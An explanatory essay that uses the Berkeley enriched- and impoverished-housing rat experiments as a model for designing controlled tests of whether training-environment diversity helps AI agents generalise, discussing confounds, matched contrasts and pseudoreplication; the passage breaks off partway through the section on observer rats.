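# Enriched and Impoverished Housing Experiments as a Model for Testing How Training Environment Diversity Affects AI Agents

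## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that observes a situation, acts on it and learns from what happens. Developers train agents largely in simulated environments, such as games, mock websites, coding sandboxes and puzzle generators. An agent trained in many of these environments often does well in one it has never encountered. The variety may explain this, but an agent with more varied training has usually also had more training. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that every new environment automatically brings new tasks and new records of an agent attempting them. The amount of data therefore grows with the variety, and the amount of computation grows with the data. When the agent then succeeds in a new environment, we cannot tell from that success alone whether variety, data or computation was responsible.

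Psychologists at the University of California, Berkeley, faced a similar problem in the late 1950s. Mark Rosenzweig and his colleagues wanted to know whether an animal's surroundings change its brain, but animals from different surroundings also tend to differ in ancestry and diet. In *Effects of Environmental Complexity and Training on Brain Chemistry and Anatomy*, Rosenzweig, Krech and colleagues (1961) therefore compared pairs of rats from the same litter. At weaning, they randomly assigned one rat to an enriched condition (EC), in a large cage with other rats and a supply of objects, and the other to an impoverished condition (IC), alone in a bare cage. Both had unlimited food and water. The rats reached the chemical laboratory under code numbers, so the people who dissected and measured their brains did not know which rat had lived where. If the EC rat differs from its littermate in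 the same direction in pair after pair, something about the two conditions must be the cause. The pairing cannot separate the effects of company, objects and handling, which all changed together, so researchers needed further experiments with more control groups to do that.

An AI researcher could reason about agents in the same way by matching two training runs as closely as possible, changing the environments, and then separating out the effects of whatever else changed with them. The question is whether anyone has done this well enough to attribute differences between the agents to variety itself. That question is hard to state without a few terms that researchers use in conflicting ways.

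### A sorting agent

An agent might be trained to sort numbers. It sees a row, such as 3 1 2, and can swap any two numbers on each move. It receives a reward of 1 when the row is in ascending order. After training, an experimenter first gives it longer rows than any it has practised on, then puts it in a maze, where it sees a grid instead of a row and walks instead of swapping.

The first half of this example has a real counterpart. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built a sorting exercise in which a language model has to write out the whole sorted list in one go, without running code. A sorting program would do the job better, but the researchers want the model to practise the reasoning, much as a teacher makes a pupil multiply by hand.

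Their exercise has three parts: a template for the question, a program that generates problems, and a program that checks answers. Together these make up an **environment**. A single problem drawn from it, such as "sort 5 2 9 1", is an **instance**. One environment can supply unlimited instances. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators of this kind in algebra, logic, graph theory and other fields, each with its own checker and adjustable difficulty. An agent trained on a million instances from just one of these generators would have seen a lot of data but only one environment.

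What counts as a *new* environment is less settled than it looks. Zhang and colleagues define an environment as an executable set of rules, which fixes the actions available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback comes back. A goal inside those rules is only a task. They also propose a test for whether two environments really differ from the agent's side. Let $z_{1:H}$ be the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, and let $\pi$ be some way of acting. The distance between environments $E$ and $E'$ is then

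$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E),\; P(z_{1:H}\mid \pi,E')\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In words: try every way of acting from some chosen set, and keep the one that best tells the two environments apart. If even that one produces identical records, the distance is zero and the agent has gained nothing new. Rewriting the sorting exercise in another programming language would score zero.

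If the agent is then asked to sort in descending order, Zhang and colleagues would call this a new task in an old environment, because only the goal has changed. Under the definition in *RLVE*, it would be a new environment with its own template and checker. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments, including Sudoku, integration and path-finding in graphs, but on a strict reading nearly all of them share one set of rules, in which the agent reads a question, writes an answer and gets a score. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses only five environments, but these include a shopping website, a simulated household and a crafting game, and they differ in what the agent observes and what it can do. The two totals are therefore not directly comparable, because they count different kinds of things.

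He, Chen and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* by distinguishing three degrees of change. New *content* is a fresh problem under the same rules, such as another row of numbers to sort. New *structure* is a change in the tools or the way the world responds. For example, the sorting agent might have to lift a number out and insert it elsewhere instead of swapping. A new *world* is a separate site, app or body of material with its own state, and the maze would presumably belong in this category. A broader usage counts any distinct world, game, tool set or problem type with its own rules as an environment. This covers all these studies, but it means that "environment diversity" tells readers very little until a researcher states how many environments there were and how they differed.

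### Two ways to train, and what they cost

Training changes the agent's **policy**, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything observed so far. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy of an agent built on a language model as the model's internal parameters.

**Reinforcement learning** lets the agent try things and makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Formally, the aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted return,

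$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}r_{k}\Big],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The row 3 1 2 needs two swaps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that finds them at once earns a return of 0.9, since the first step counts as step zero. One that blunders about and finishes on its sixth swap earns about 0.59. Training pushes it toward the shorter route without anyone having shown it that route.

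In **imitation learning**, the learner copies recorded demonstrations. A sorting program or a stronger model sorts a few thousand rows and records every swap, and the learner trains to reproduce the recorded swap at each point. Li and colleagues describe this as the traditional approach for language-model agents and reinforcement learning as the newer one.

The choice of training method affects what an experimenter can control. A recorded set of solutions has the same size and contents for every agent that learns from it. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes its own data as it goes, so two agents given the same thousand puzzles will soon have had different experiences. The better agent's attempts will also be shorter, because it finishes sooner.

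**Compute** is the arithmetic done in training, which in reinforcement learning includes generating the agent's own attempts. An agent that tries each of 1,000 rows eight times must generate 8,000 attempts, though it sees only 1,000 distinct puzzles. Zeng and colleagues remark that generating attempts is typically the bottleneck when language models train this way. Environments also differ in how much compute each puzzle takes. A maze may take forty moves where a short row takes four, so an agent that swaps half its sorting practice for mazes can use far more compute on the same number of puzzles. Researchers measure compute in arithmetic operations or, more loosely, in tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

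### Confounds and tests

A **confound** is a difference between two groups, other than the one under study, that could also explain a result. Suppose one agent trains on 10,000 sorting puzzles, and a second trains on 10,000 puzzles from each of ten environments, including sorting. If the second does better in the maze, the reason could be that it trained in ten environments instead of one, but it could also be that it trained on 100,000 puzzles instead of 10,000, perhaps with ten times the compute.

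Relevance is a less obvious confound. If one of the nine extra environments was a route-planning puzzle, the second agent has practised something close to mazes, and the other eight environments may have contributed nothing. An experimenter who checked only the total data and compute would miss this.

The remedy is a **matched contrast**, a comparison of training runs that are alike in every listed respect except the one under study. The respects are listed because nobody can match everything. For example, cutting the second agent to 1,000 puzzles per environment gives both agents the same total number of puzzles, but leaves the second with a tenth of the first's sorting practice.

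An **in-distribution test** uses new instances of environments from training, and an **out-of-distribution test** uses environments, or kinds of environment, that were absent from training. The maze is out-of-distribution for an agent that has only ever sorted. Longer rows are a hard in-distribution test if "in-distribution" refers to the environment and not to the difficulty. Statistically, rows of twenty numbers do lie outside the distribution if training stopped at ten, but the rules are the same and only the difficulty has changed. It is useful to separate a change in difficulty from a change of environment, as Xi and colleagues do. One set of their tests moves between easy and hard tasks in the same environment, and another moves to environments the agent has not trained in.

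The two tests support different conclusions. Zeng and colleagues point out that anyone who can sort $N+1$ numbers can sort $N$, by adding a number smaller than all the rest and dropping it afterwards. Being able to sort $N$ numbers doesn't guarantee being able to sort $N+1$, so an agent that handles longer rows has learned more than the particular rows it practised on. It may still have learned only to sort, and only a test like the maze can show whether it learned anything else.

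Even the maze is an imperfect test when the agent is a language model, because it has almost certainly read about mazes before its training as an agent began. "Absent from training" can then only mean absent from the stage of training under study. Unseen environments also differ in how novel they are. For their out-of-distribution test, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments at random and draw 50 problems from each. No training run in those experiments uses these environments, but they come from the same source as the training environments and have the same question-and-answer form, so the test is less demanding than moving from rows to mazes.

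### Who has compared agents with caged rats

There is already a small literature comparing enriched housing with the training of agents. *DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe and colleagues, 2020), by four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, introduced a simulator for building two-dimensional grid worlds in which several agents or human players can move pieces around a board. The paper begins with laboratory rodents, describing enriched cages with more space, more companions, changing toys and feeding places, and a running wheel. It cites a 2000 review by the neuroscientists Henriette van Praag, Gerd Kempermann and Fred Gage for the effects on brain and behaviour, but does not mention Rosenzweig.

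They use the rodent experiments to argue that environments deserve study in their own right. They ask why tic-tac-toe produces only trivial complexity while Go produces so much, a difference that the size of the game cannot fully explain. They call the general puzzle "the problem problem" and see two obstacles to working on it. Machine-learning researchers know how to run controlled experiments but seldom know how to design games, and the field's culture treats deliberate changes to an environment as "hand-crafting" or "cheating". A simulator that makes small worlds easy to build and alter is meant to help with both.

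The rodent passage is little more than an illustration in an argument about AI, because housing could strongly affect rats even if training environments had no effect on artificial agents. The tic-tac-toe and Go examples support the argument better because they concern things that game-playing programs learn. Beattie and colleagues claim only that environments matter and that experimenters should vary them deliberately. They do not claim that agents with more varied training cope better with new situations, and they do not compare agents from rich and bare environments. Their worked example trains an agent on a single game, a spatial version of rock-paper-scissors, against opponents with fixed strategies.

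They write that the effects of enrichment are thought to come from the interaction of the factors, "not any single factor in isolation". If something similar holds for agents, variety might help only when there is enough data in each environment. In that case, researchers who ran an experiment at one small budget would wrongly conclude that variety does nothing. Varying the number of environments at several budgets would guard against that.

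Saxena and McNaughton (2024), in *Bridging Neuroscience and AI*, go further and propose enrichment as a biological model of forward transfer, which means learning a new task faster because of earlier learning. Their example is a student who finds a first lecture on deep learning easy after a term of linear algebra. They concede that enrichment studies have used many different designs, and that researchers still have to work out which kinds of enrichment and which changes in the brain contribute to faster learning. Their proposal also reveals an ambiguity in what it means to "cope" with a new situation, because forward transfer concerns the speed of learning, while many tests of AI agents allow no further learning and score the agent as it is. For the sorting agent, the number of mazes it solves on arrival is a separate measurement from the number it needs to practise on before it solves most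 of them, and an agent could do badly on the first and well on the second.

Other researchers have made the comparison in the opposite direction, using artificial networks to explain brains. *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference* represents an enriched environment by adding a few clusters of stimuli to those a simulated network already receives, then tests whether the network shows changes known from animals. *Enriched experience increases reciprocal synaptic connectivity and coding sparsity in higher-order cortex* takes predictions about connections between neurons from theoretical network models and tests them on enriched animals, with exercise-only animals as controls.

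Unlike work of that kind, a test of environment diversity does not require any likeness between brains and artificial networks. It takes only the method of comparison from the housing experiments, just as a drug trial can use random assignment in the same way as a fertiliser trial, even though patients and crops are very different. In one respect the method suits agents better than rats, because littermates are only similar, while an AI researcher can make two exact copies of a network, train one on sorting alone and the other on sorting and several unrelated puzzles, and put both in the same maze.

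## The Berkeley housing experiments

The housing experiments grew out of a 1950s study in which the psychologists Rosenzweig and David Krech and the biochemist Edward Bennett looked for a link between a rat's brain chemistry and its skill at solving problems. They measured the activity of acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down one of the chemicals nerve cells use to signal to each other. Rosenzweig and Bennett (1996), in *Psychobiology of plasticity*, recall their surprise when they compared rats from six behavioural tests. Enzyme activity in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, was highest in rats that had worked on harder problems, lower in rats that had worked on easier ones, and lowest in rats with no training. This suggested that training was changing the rats' brain chemistry.

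They checked this by training some rats on a difficult problem and leaving their littermates untrained, and the trained rats had more enzyme activity afterward. Training rats takes a lot of time and money, though, so the group tried putting them in surroundings where they could learn informally, following a model from students of the psychologist Donald Hebb. Krech, Rosenzweig and Bennett published the first housing experiment in 1960. The anatomist Marian Diamond joined them to repeat it, and Rosenzweig and colleagues wrote up the repeat in 1961 and published it in a journal the next year. In 1964 the four reviewed their results in *Science*.

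Many colleagues did not believe the first reports. Hebb had proposed that use changes the nervous system, but he warned the group that more important claims need more careful tests. The group spent much of the next decade repeating the experiment.

### How an experiment ran

Bennett and Rosenzweig (1977), in *Behavioral and Biochemical Methods to Study Brain Responses to Environment and Experience*, explain how the group chose its rats. They excluded runts and sick animals. As far as they could, they used litters with at least one rat of the right sex for every condition, and only litters in which body weights varied by no more than 15%. They then assigned littermates to conditions at random. Each experiment used one sex because males and females differ in brain size and mixed groups fight and breed. Females also showed smaller effects than males, so the results below, nearly all from males,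 probably overstate the effects in a mixed population.

*Effects of Environmental Enrichment and Impoverishment on Rat Cerebral Cortex* (Diamond, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 1972) describes a typical version of the two conditions. In the enriched condition (EC), 10 to 12 rats lived in a cage measuring 70 by 70 by 46 cm. Each day the experimenters put in a different selection of objects, usually about six from a stock of 25 that included ladders, tunnels and swings. The rats also spent 30 minutes a day in a separate box, where the experimenters rearranged the barriers daily to make a new maze. In the impoverished condition (IC), each rat lived alone in a cage measuring 34 by 20 by 20 cm, with solid side walls, and could neither see nor touch another rat. The IC cages were in a separate, fairly quiet room.

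The earliest experiments also gave EC rats formal training in several mazes. The group dropped the training by 1968, after finding that it added nothing to the effects on the brain.

The EC cage was larger than the IC cage but more crowded. It had 4,900 square centimetres of floor for up to twelve rats, or about 410 each when full, while an IC rat had 680 to itself. EC rats still had more places to go and more to climb on.

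Some rats entered their cages at weaning, at about 25 days old, and others at 60 or 105 days. They stayed for 30 or 80 days before the experimenters killed them and compared their brains. The researchers cut out standard blocks of cortex and weighed them. To measure depth, they sliced the brain into sections 10 or 20 thousandths of a millimetre thick, projected each section at 22.5 times its size, traced the outline and measured the tracing with a ruler. A rat's cortex is only about two millimetres thick, so a 5% difference comes to roughly two millimetres on the tracing. Someone who knew which rat was which could easily bias a measurement by that much. The code numbers on the brains guarded against this.

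### The enzyme result and the heavier cortex

In the first experiment, Rosenzweig and colleagues expected enriched housing to raise the activity of cholinesterase (the general name for enzymes of this type) throughout the brain. They measured activity per milligram of tissue in 75 littermate pairs from six strains of rat. In the EC rats, activity was higher below the cortex, as predicted, but lower in the cortex, which they could not explain. They repeated the experiment with 42 new pairs from four of the strains and got the same result.

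This time they also weighed separate parts of the brain. The cortex was about 4% heavier in the EC rats than in their littermates, although whole brains differed by less than 1%. In the areas of cortex that handle sight and touch, total enzyme activity was about 1% higher in the EC rats, but it was spread through 4% more tissue. Activity per milligram should therefore have been about 3% lower (1.01/1.04 ≈ 0.97), which is the drop they had measured.

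The heavier cortex was an accidental discovery. Nobody was hoping to find it, so wishful thinking is unlikely to have biased the measurements. But researchers who compare many parts of the brain on several measures will sometimes find a difference by chance, so Rosenzweig and colleagues went back to the weights from the first experiment, which they had recorded before anyone suspected an effect. The sight and touch areas were 5% heavier in the EC rats there too, but the larger region around them was only 2% heavier, a difference that could have been due to chance.

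By 1964 the group was confident of both findings. In *Chemical and anatomical plasticity of brain*, Bennett, Diamond and Krech (1964) reported that EC rats had a heavier and thicker cortex than IC littermates, with more total acetylcholinesterase activity. Rosenzweig and Bennett simplified the earlier results when they wrote in 1996 that the first housing experiment had increased enzyme activity in the cortex. Activity per milligram had gone down, and total activity in the sight and touch areas had gone up by a statistically insignificant 1.5%. Weight proved to be a more dependable measure. By 1977 Bennett and Rosenzweig listed tissue weight and the ratio of RNA to DNA in the cortex as the most stable effects of environment on the brain.

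Rosenzweig and Bennett list what later work found in the extra tissue: larger nerve cells, about 10% more of the small spines on which cells receive signals, and at least 25% more branching. They take this as a sign of greater processing capacity in that part of the cortex, which is a reasonable guess, but brain weight alone is a poor guide to ability. The S1 strain did better than the S3 strain on several learning tests, yet its brains were lighter on every measure Rosenzweig and colleagues took. The 1964 article concluded only that the brain responds to pressure from the environment.

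### How large and how consistent the differences were

Diamond and colleagues brought together several years of results from male S1 rats. The table gives their figures for the occipital cortex, which is at the back of the brain and mainly processes vision, and the somesthetic cortex, which processes touch. Each percentage is the average amount by which EC exceeded IC. The half pairs presumably come from counting each tie as half a pair.

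| Days in the condition | Region | Measure | EC greater by | Pairs in which EC was greater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–55 | Occipital | Weight | 10.4% | 116 of 135 |
| 25–55 | Occipital | Depth | 4.6% | 23 of 30 |
| 25–55 | Somesthetic | Weight | 4.7% | 99.5 of 135 |
| 25–55 | Somesthetic | Depth | 2.2% | 20 of 31 |
| 60–90 | Occipital | Weight | 7.8% | 64.5 of 87 |
| 60–90 | Occipital | Depth | 6.2% | 45 of 50 |
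| 60–90 | Somesthetic | Weight | 4.9% | 66.5 of 87 |
| 60–90 | Somesthetic | Depth | 3.6% | 38 of 50 |

In the younger group, the EC rat had the heavier occipital cortex in 116 of the 135 pairs, compared with about 67 expected if housing had no effect. The other 19 pairs showed no advantage for EC, so housing shifted the average but did not decide the outcome for every rat.

The weights come from 13 experiments on the younger rats and 8 on the older ones, spread over about three years. The difference appeared in all 21, though it was small in some. Diamond and colleagues found no drift over the years and no effect of season.

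More time in the cages did not produce a bigger difference. Rats that spent days 60 to 90 in the two conditions differed more in cortical depth than rats that spent days 25 to 105 there, and significantly so in 23 of the 26 places compared. The weakest results came from 18 pairs that entered at 105 days of age and stayed for 80 days. Their cortical depth differed significantly in only four places, by 4 or 5%. With about two dozen places tested, about one significant difference would be expected by chance. But the four places were next to each other, in the region where the other groups had shown their largest effects, so chance is not a very good explanation. The small number of pairs probably explains part of the weakness.

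Age mattered less than the group had expected. They began with newly weaned rats because they thought only a young brain might be this changeable, but Rosenzweig and Bennett report similar effects in rats that were 285 days old when they entered the conditions. Spending two hours a day in the enriched cage over 30 or 54 days also had much the same effect as living there full-time.

### What splitting a litter controls

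The differences between strains show why the pairing was necessary. Rosenzweig and colleagues found that the largest gap between strains in the weight of the whole cortex was five times the largest gap that housing produced within a strain. For enzyme activity per milligram in the sight and touch areas, strains differed by up to 18% and the two housing conditions by about 4% at most. If the EC rats had come mainly from one strain and the IC rats from another, the difference between strains would have outweighed the effect of housing. Putting one littermate in each condition gives both groups the same mix of parents, pregnancies and maternal care before weaning. The rats that entered at 60 or 105 days had lived in ordinary colony cages until then, so they shared a longer history.

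Genetic similarity alone would not have worked as well. Bennett and Rosenzweig tried a highly inbred strain to reduce the scatter in their measurements, but its brains varied as much as those of their usual S1 stock. Littermates also differ in their position in the womb and, unless the strain is fully inbred, in their genes. Random assignment keeps these differences from systematically favouring either condition, because the larger or livelier member of a pair is equally likely to go into either cage. Chance can easily favour EC in a single pair, but the differences should nearly even out over 135 pairs.

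Pairing littermates also protected the comparison from some measurement errors. When Rosenzweig and colleagues cut a brain into 15 parts, the tissue lost 5 to 8% of its weight through evaporation, depending on the humidity of the room. This loss was larger than the 4% difference they were reporting. If they had dissected all the EC brains on a humid day and all the IC brains on a dry one, the weather could have created a false difference between the groups. Instead, they dissected littermates one straight after the other, in random order within each pair, so both brains dried by about the same amount.

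None of this controls for the differences that began when the rats entered their cages. Besides the company, the objects and the daily handling, an EC rat had a larger area to move about in and almost certainly got more exercise. Its littermate lived in a quieter room, which in the earliest experiments was also dimmer. Both had unlimited food, but they may not have eaten the same amount. *Chemical and anatomical plasticity of brain* (Rosenzweig, Bennett and Diamond, 1972), a later chapter that shares its main title with the 1964 article, reported that rats caged singly ate more than rats in enriched group cages.

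The design therefore measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the cages, including any effect that depends on two differences occurring together. For example, some objects may interest a rat only when other rats are using them. If the EC cortex is 10.4% heavier, testing more pairs would make that figure more precise, but it would not show how much of the difference came from company and how much from objects. Comparing only EC and IC also cannot show whether EC added something to the brain or IC took something away, so the researchers ran a third, intermediate condition.

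### Twelve rats in one cage

The table counts pairs of rats, which makes the evidence look larger than it is. A bully, an infection, or an unusually good set of ladders in one EC cage affects all twelve rats there. An experimenter who measures their brains has twelve measurements, but in this respect only one trial of the enriched cage.

*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) defines the **experimental unit** as whatever the researcher assigns to a condition independently and at random. The sample size is the number of these units. Treating several measurements of one unit as several units is **pseudoreplication**. For example, weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each gives ten measurements, but a researcher still can't use them to draw conclusions about males and females in general.

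Lazic and colleagues require that experimental units be randomly assigned, that the researcher apply the treatment to each unit separately, and that the units not influence each other. The Berkeley rats were randomly assigned to their cages, but the EC rats fail the other two criteria because they received their objects as a group and interacted for weeks. Lazic and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to define the experimental unit one level up, which here is the cage. ARRIVE Guidelines' *Study Design*, part of a reporting standard for animal research, likewise allows the experimental unit to be a single animal, a litter or a cage of animals.

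This problem mostly does not apply to the IC rats. Each had its own cage, so twelve IC rats are much closer to twelve separate trials of isolation, although they shared a room.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $d_{jk}$ be the percentage difference between the two littermates of pair $j$ in experiment $k$, and suppose each experiment uses one EC cage. Then

$$d_{jk}=\delta+c_k+e_{jk},$$

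where $\delta$ is the true average effect of the package, $c_k$ is whatever was peculiar to that cage, and $e_{jk}$ is whatever was peculiar to that pair. If the cage effects have variance $\sigma_c^2$ and the pair effects have variance $\sigma_e^2$, the average over $K$ experiments with $n$ pairs each has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{nK}.$$

Adding rats to a cage increases $n$, which shrinks only the part of the error that comes from the pairs. For illustration, suppose cages vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and pairs with one of 9. One cage with 12 pairs then gives a standard error of about 4.0 points. A researcher who ignored the cage and treated the pairs as independent would calculate about 2.6 and be overconfident. Putting 100 rats in the same cage would reduce the correct standard error only to 3.1, while using 13 cages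 of 10 pairs each would reduce it to about 1.1.

Diamond and colleagues analysed their results with a method that accounts for differences between litters but not between cages. It probably could not have accounted for cages within a single experiment. Each weight experiment had 9 to 12 pairs, enough to fill about one EC cage, and if there is only one enriched cage, the data cannot separate the effect of enrichment from the effect of that cage.

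Repeating the experiment solves the problem, and this is the main reason to believe the Berkeley weights. Each experiment used a new group of rats with its own bullies and infections, so we can treat each of the 13 experiments as a single result instead of counting the 135 pairs separately. If housing made no difference, the chance that all 13 would favour EC is 1 in 8,192, and for the 8 experiments on older rats it is 1 in 256. The depth measurements are less secure because they come from few independent enriched groups. The 31 pairs of younger rats came from 3 experiments and the 50 pairs of older rats from 4.

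Litters are a much smaller problem than cages. In many animal experiments, the researcher treats a pregnant mother and then measures her young, so the whole litter ends up in one condition. In The Transmitter's *Few autism researchers control for the litter effect this needs to change*, researchers who use rodents to study autism warn that false positives become more common as the number of litters falls, and that variation between litters can also hide a real effect. Lazic and colleagues checked 200 papers that treated parents and measured offspring, and found that only 22% had counted the correct unit. The Berkeley group compared littermates with each other, so anything they shared cancelled out. The group also used many litters, and the 42 pairs in the 1961 paper came from 40 of them.

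Repeats in one laboratory still share much, including the staff, the building and the stock of toys. When the Berkeley group ran several enriched cages at once, they sometimes rotated each group of rats through all the cages, so even those groups had the same objects. Reports from other laboratories are therefore stronger evidence. Bennett and Rosenzweig describe work in Argentina by Pedro Ferchmin and colleagues, who found a heavier cerebrum after only four days of enrichment. Ferchmin's team used a different setup from Berkeley's, moving the rats between four cages twice a day and putting timid newcomers in with experienced rats that served as guides.

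Differences between enriched cages are useful if the claim is about enrichment in general. Lazic and colleagues argue that testing one strain of each kind can't show that outbred mice are cleverer than inbred mice, however many mice are tested, because the two strains may differ for some other reason. Similarly, a hundred copies of one enriched cage would show only what that cage does. An AI researcher who trains ten copies of an agent on a single collection of 50 puzzles learns only about that collection, and would need several different collections to learn about the effect of variety. The Berkeley group varied its enriched cages over the years, and Bennett and Rosenzweig concluded that neither the exact size of the cage nor the exact choice of objects seemed to matter.

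## Experiments that separated the components of enriched housing

Over the next two decades the Berkeley group and its critics varied the differences between EC and IC one or a few at a time. They usually kept the litter design, placing each of three, four or five brothers in a different kind of cage.

### Whether enrichment helped or isolation harmed

Diamond and colleagues added a middle condition between EC and IC by putting a third brother in the standard colony condition (SC), where three rats shared a cage the size of an IC cage, with wire bars instead of solid walls. They kept 22 of these triplets in the three conditions from day 25 to day 55 and another 21 from day 60 to day 90. Enrichment would account for the difference between the EC and IC cortex if the SC cortex resembled the IC cortex, while isolation would account for it if the SC cortex resembled the EC cortex.

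The relative effects of enrichment and isolation varied by brain region and age. In the younger rats, SC fell about halfway between the other two groups near the top of the brain, so enrichment and isolation contributed about equally. Lower down the side, only isolation had a significant effect. In the older rats, enrichment had more influence on the upper part of the visual cortex, while isolation mattered more in some regions further forward. The only result common to both ages was that isolation accounted for most of the difference at the side of the brain. That region includes the auditory cortex, and Diamond and colleagues suspect that the quiet IC room understimulated it.

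Cummins, Walsh and colleagues attribute the differences between enriched and isolated animals to isolation. In *A Developmental Theory of Environmental Enrichment*, they note that these differences are most apparent in rats with low brain weights. They propose that certain neurons need stimulation to develop, and that these neurons had fallen behind in the isolated rats while the enriched rats' brains developed normally.

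Rosenzweig and Bennett (1978) reject the related idea that enrichment merely speeds up maturation in *How Plastic Is the Nervous System?*. The weight of the cortex relative to the rest of the brain falls as a rat ages, but it is higher in EC rats than in IC rats, so the enriched rats look younger on this measure. The effects in adult rats are also evidence against the idea. These findings are decent evidence against a general delay in the IC rats' maturation, but they don't rule out a problem confined to one class of neurons.

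The SC rats can't settle whether enrichment helps or isolation harms, because the answer depends partly on what we consider normal for a rat, and comparing cages can't establish that. In *Social Grouping Cannot Account for Cerebral or Behavioral Effects of Enriched Environments*, Rosenzweig, Bennett and colleagues (1977) also kept groups of twelve rats outdoors, in a concrete pit nine metres square with a layer of earth, branches, stones and weeds. These rats had a heavier cortex than their brothers in EC. The EC cage was therefore impoverished compared with the pit, and Cummins and Walsh could say the same of SC.

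### Objects without company, and company without objects

An EC rat had up to eleven companions, so company might have caused the brain changes. Rosenzweig and Bennett tested this in 1972 by putting rats in the enriched cage alone. *Direct Contact with Enriched Environment Is Required to Alter Cerebral Weights* (Ferchmin, Bennett and Rosenzweig, 1973) reports that the lone rats' brains changed only slightly. Company might have been essential, or the lone rats might have been inactive and ignored the objects. To encourage activity, the experimenters tried running the sessions in the dark part of the daily cycle, when rats are most active, or giving small doses of a stimulant drug. Lone rats then developed the typical EC effects.

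Company is therefore not necessary, though it may get a rat to move among the objects. Results with the stimulant methamphetamine fit this explanation. When the experimenters gave it to rats in a group, the brain effects of EC grew larger even though the rats had less contact with each other. But the drug might also change the brain by itself, so a better test would keep lone rats active without one.

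Bennett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (1977) separated maze training from social contact in *Maze Training Alters Brain Anatomy and Cortical RNA/DNA*. Each rat lived alone in a large cage with food on the floor, water at the top, and a flat plastic maze in between. Rats that eat dry pellets like to drink often, so they ran the maze repeatedly. The experimenters changed the maze's barriers every day for 29 days. When they timed six additional rats, the median run time on the harder barrier patterns fell from 25 seconds to 8 by the fourth attempt.

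Some brothers lived alone with the same box but no barriers. Others lived in groups of twelve in a large cage without objects. The table shows how far each condition exceeded IC in five experiments, with 29 rats per condition. The last column gives the ratio of RNA to DNA. A cell's DNA stays constant while its RNA can rise with demand, so a higher ratio suggests more active cells.

| Condition | Company | Contents of the large cage | Weight of occipital cortex | Weight of whole cortex | RNA/DNA in occipital cortex |
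|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC | 11 rats | Changing objects | +6.2% | +4.9% | +6.1% |
| Group only | 11 rats | No objects | +4.7% | +3.2% | +3.6% |
| Alone with maze | None | Maze that changed daily | +4.5% | +2.9% | +5.0% |
| Alone with empty box | None | Same box, no barriers | −0.1% | +0.7% | +1.5% |

The rats with the empty box had just as large a cage and climbed through the box to reach their water. The experimenters handled all the solitary rats daily. Yet the brains of the empty-box rats hardly differed from those of IC rats, so space, climbing and handling can't explain the maze's effect. Bennett and colleagues conclude that learning was responsible. This is plausible, but barriers also lengthen the route and give a rat more surfaces to touch, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate learning.

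The empty-box control had another small flaw. Rats with the changing maze moved to a different cage each day, while rats with the empty box stayed in the same cage. In four other experiments, some rats stayed in one cage with a simple maze that never changed. Their occipital cortex was still 4.8% heavier than that of IC rats, so moving between cages wasn't necessary for this effect.

Those four experiments also come closest to testing variety itself, because they compare a lone rat that meets a new maze every day with a lone rat that meets the same maze every day. The changing maze increased occipital weight by 5.8% over IC and the fixed maze by 4.8%, so most of the gain came from having any maze at all. The two maze groups did not differ significantly on any measure of tissue weight, though with 23 rats per condition, the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. Variety did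 appear to matter for the RNA/DNA ratio in the occipital cortex, which was 3.2% higher with the changing maze.

The EC effect in the table can't be divided into separate shares for company and exploration. Taking the objects out of EC lowers the gain in occipital weight only from 6.2% to 4.7%, while giving a lone rat a maze raises the gain from roughly zero to 4.5%. If company and exploration made separate contributions, EC should have produced a gain of around 9%, assuming that objects do about as much as a maze. Their effects apparently overlap, so adding one does less for a rat that already has the other.

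This also makes estimates of the "social share" unstable. Rosenzweig and colleagues put the effect of group living at about half that of EC in their own experiments. In the table, it is three-quarters for occipital weight and about three-fifths for the RNA/DNA ratio. Rats in the outdoor pit showed larger effects than EC rats, so the brain had not reached its limit in EC.

Rosenzweig and colleagues put 48 rats in three large cages joined by tunnels and found the same brain values with and without objects. Perhaps the company of so many rats left nothing for the objects to add. The cages may also have been enriching without objects, because a rat had to climb 20 cm up a wall, run through a tunnel and climb down the other side to get from one to the next. Rosenzweig and colleagues concede that this route may have been as complex as the simple maze.

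Cage size is easier to dismiss as a cause. In *Brain weight increases resulting from environmental enrichment*, Henderson (1970) kept mice in sets of four. A bare cage with nearly five times the floor area had no effect on brain weight, but adding objects to climb, gnaw and hide in to the large cage increased it.

### Rats that could only watch

Ferchmin and colleagues tested whether seeing, hearing and smelling an enriched environment is enough to produce the effects of living in one. They housed "observer" rats individually in small wire-mesh cages inside the EC cages. Four times a day, they moved each observer to a different EC cage, so that each day it visited all four and spent time on the floor, on both side walls and hanging from the ceiling. The observers' brothers lived in EC and IC. The two experiments began when the rats were about 25 and 65 days old, and each lasted 31 days.

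The observers remained responsive to other rats. When their cages went back into EC, the resident rats often swarmed over the cages, and 48% of observers were interacting with another rat at that moment. Fifteen minutes later, only 10% were. The residents lost interest before the observers did.

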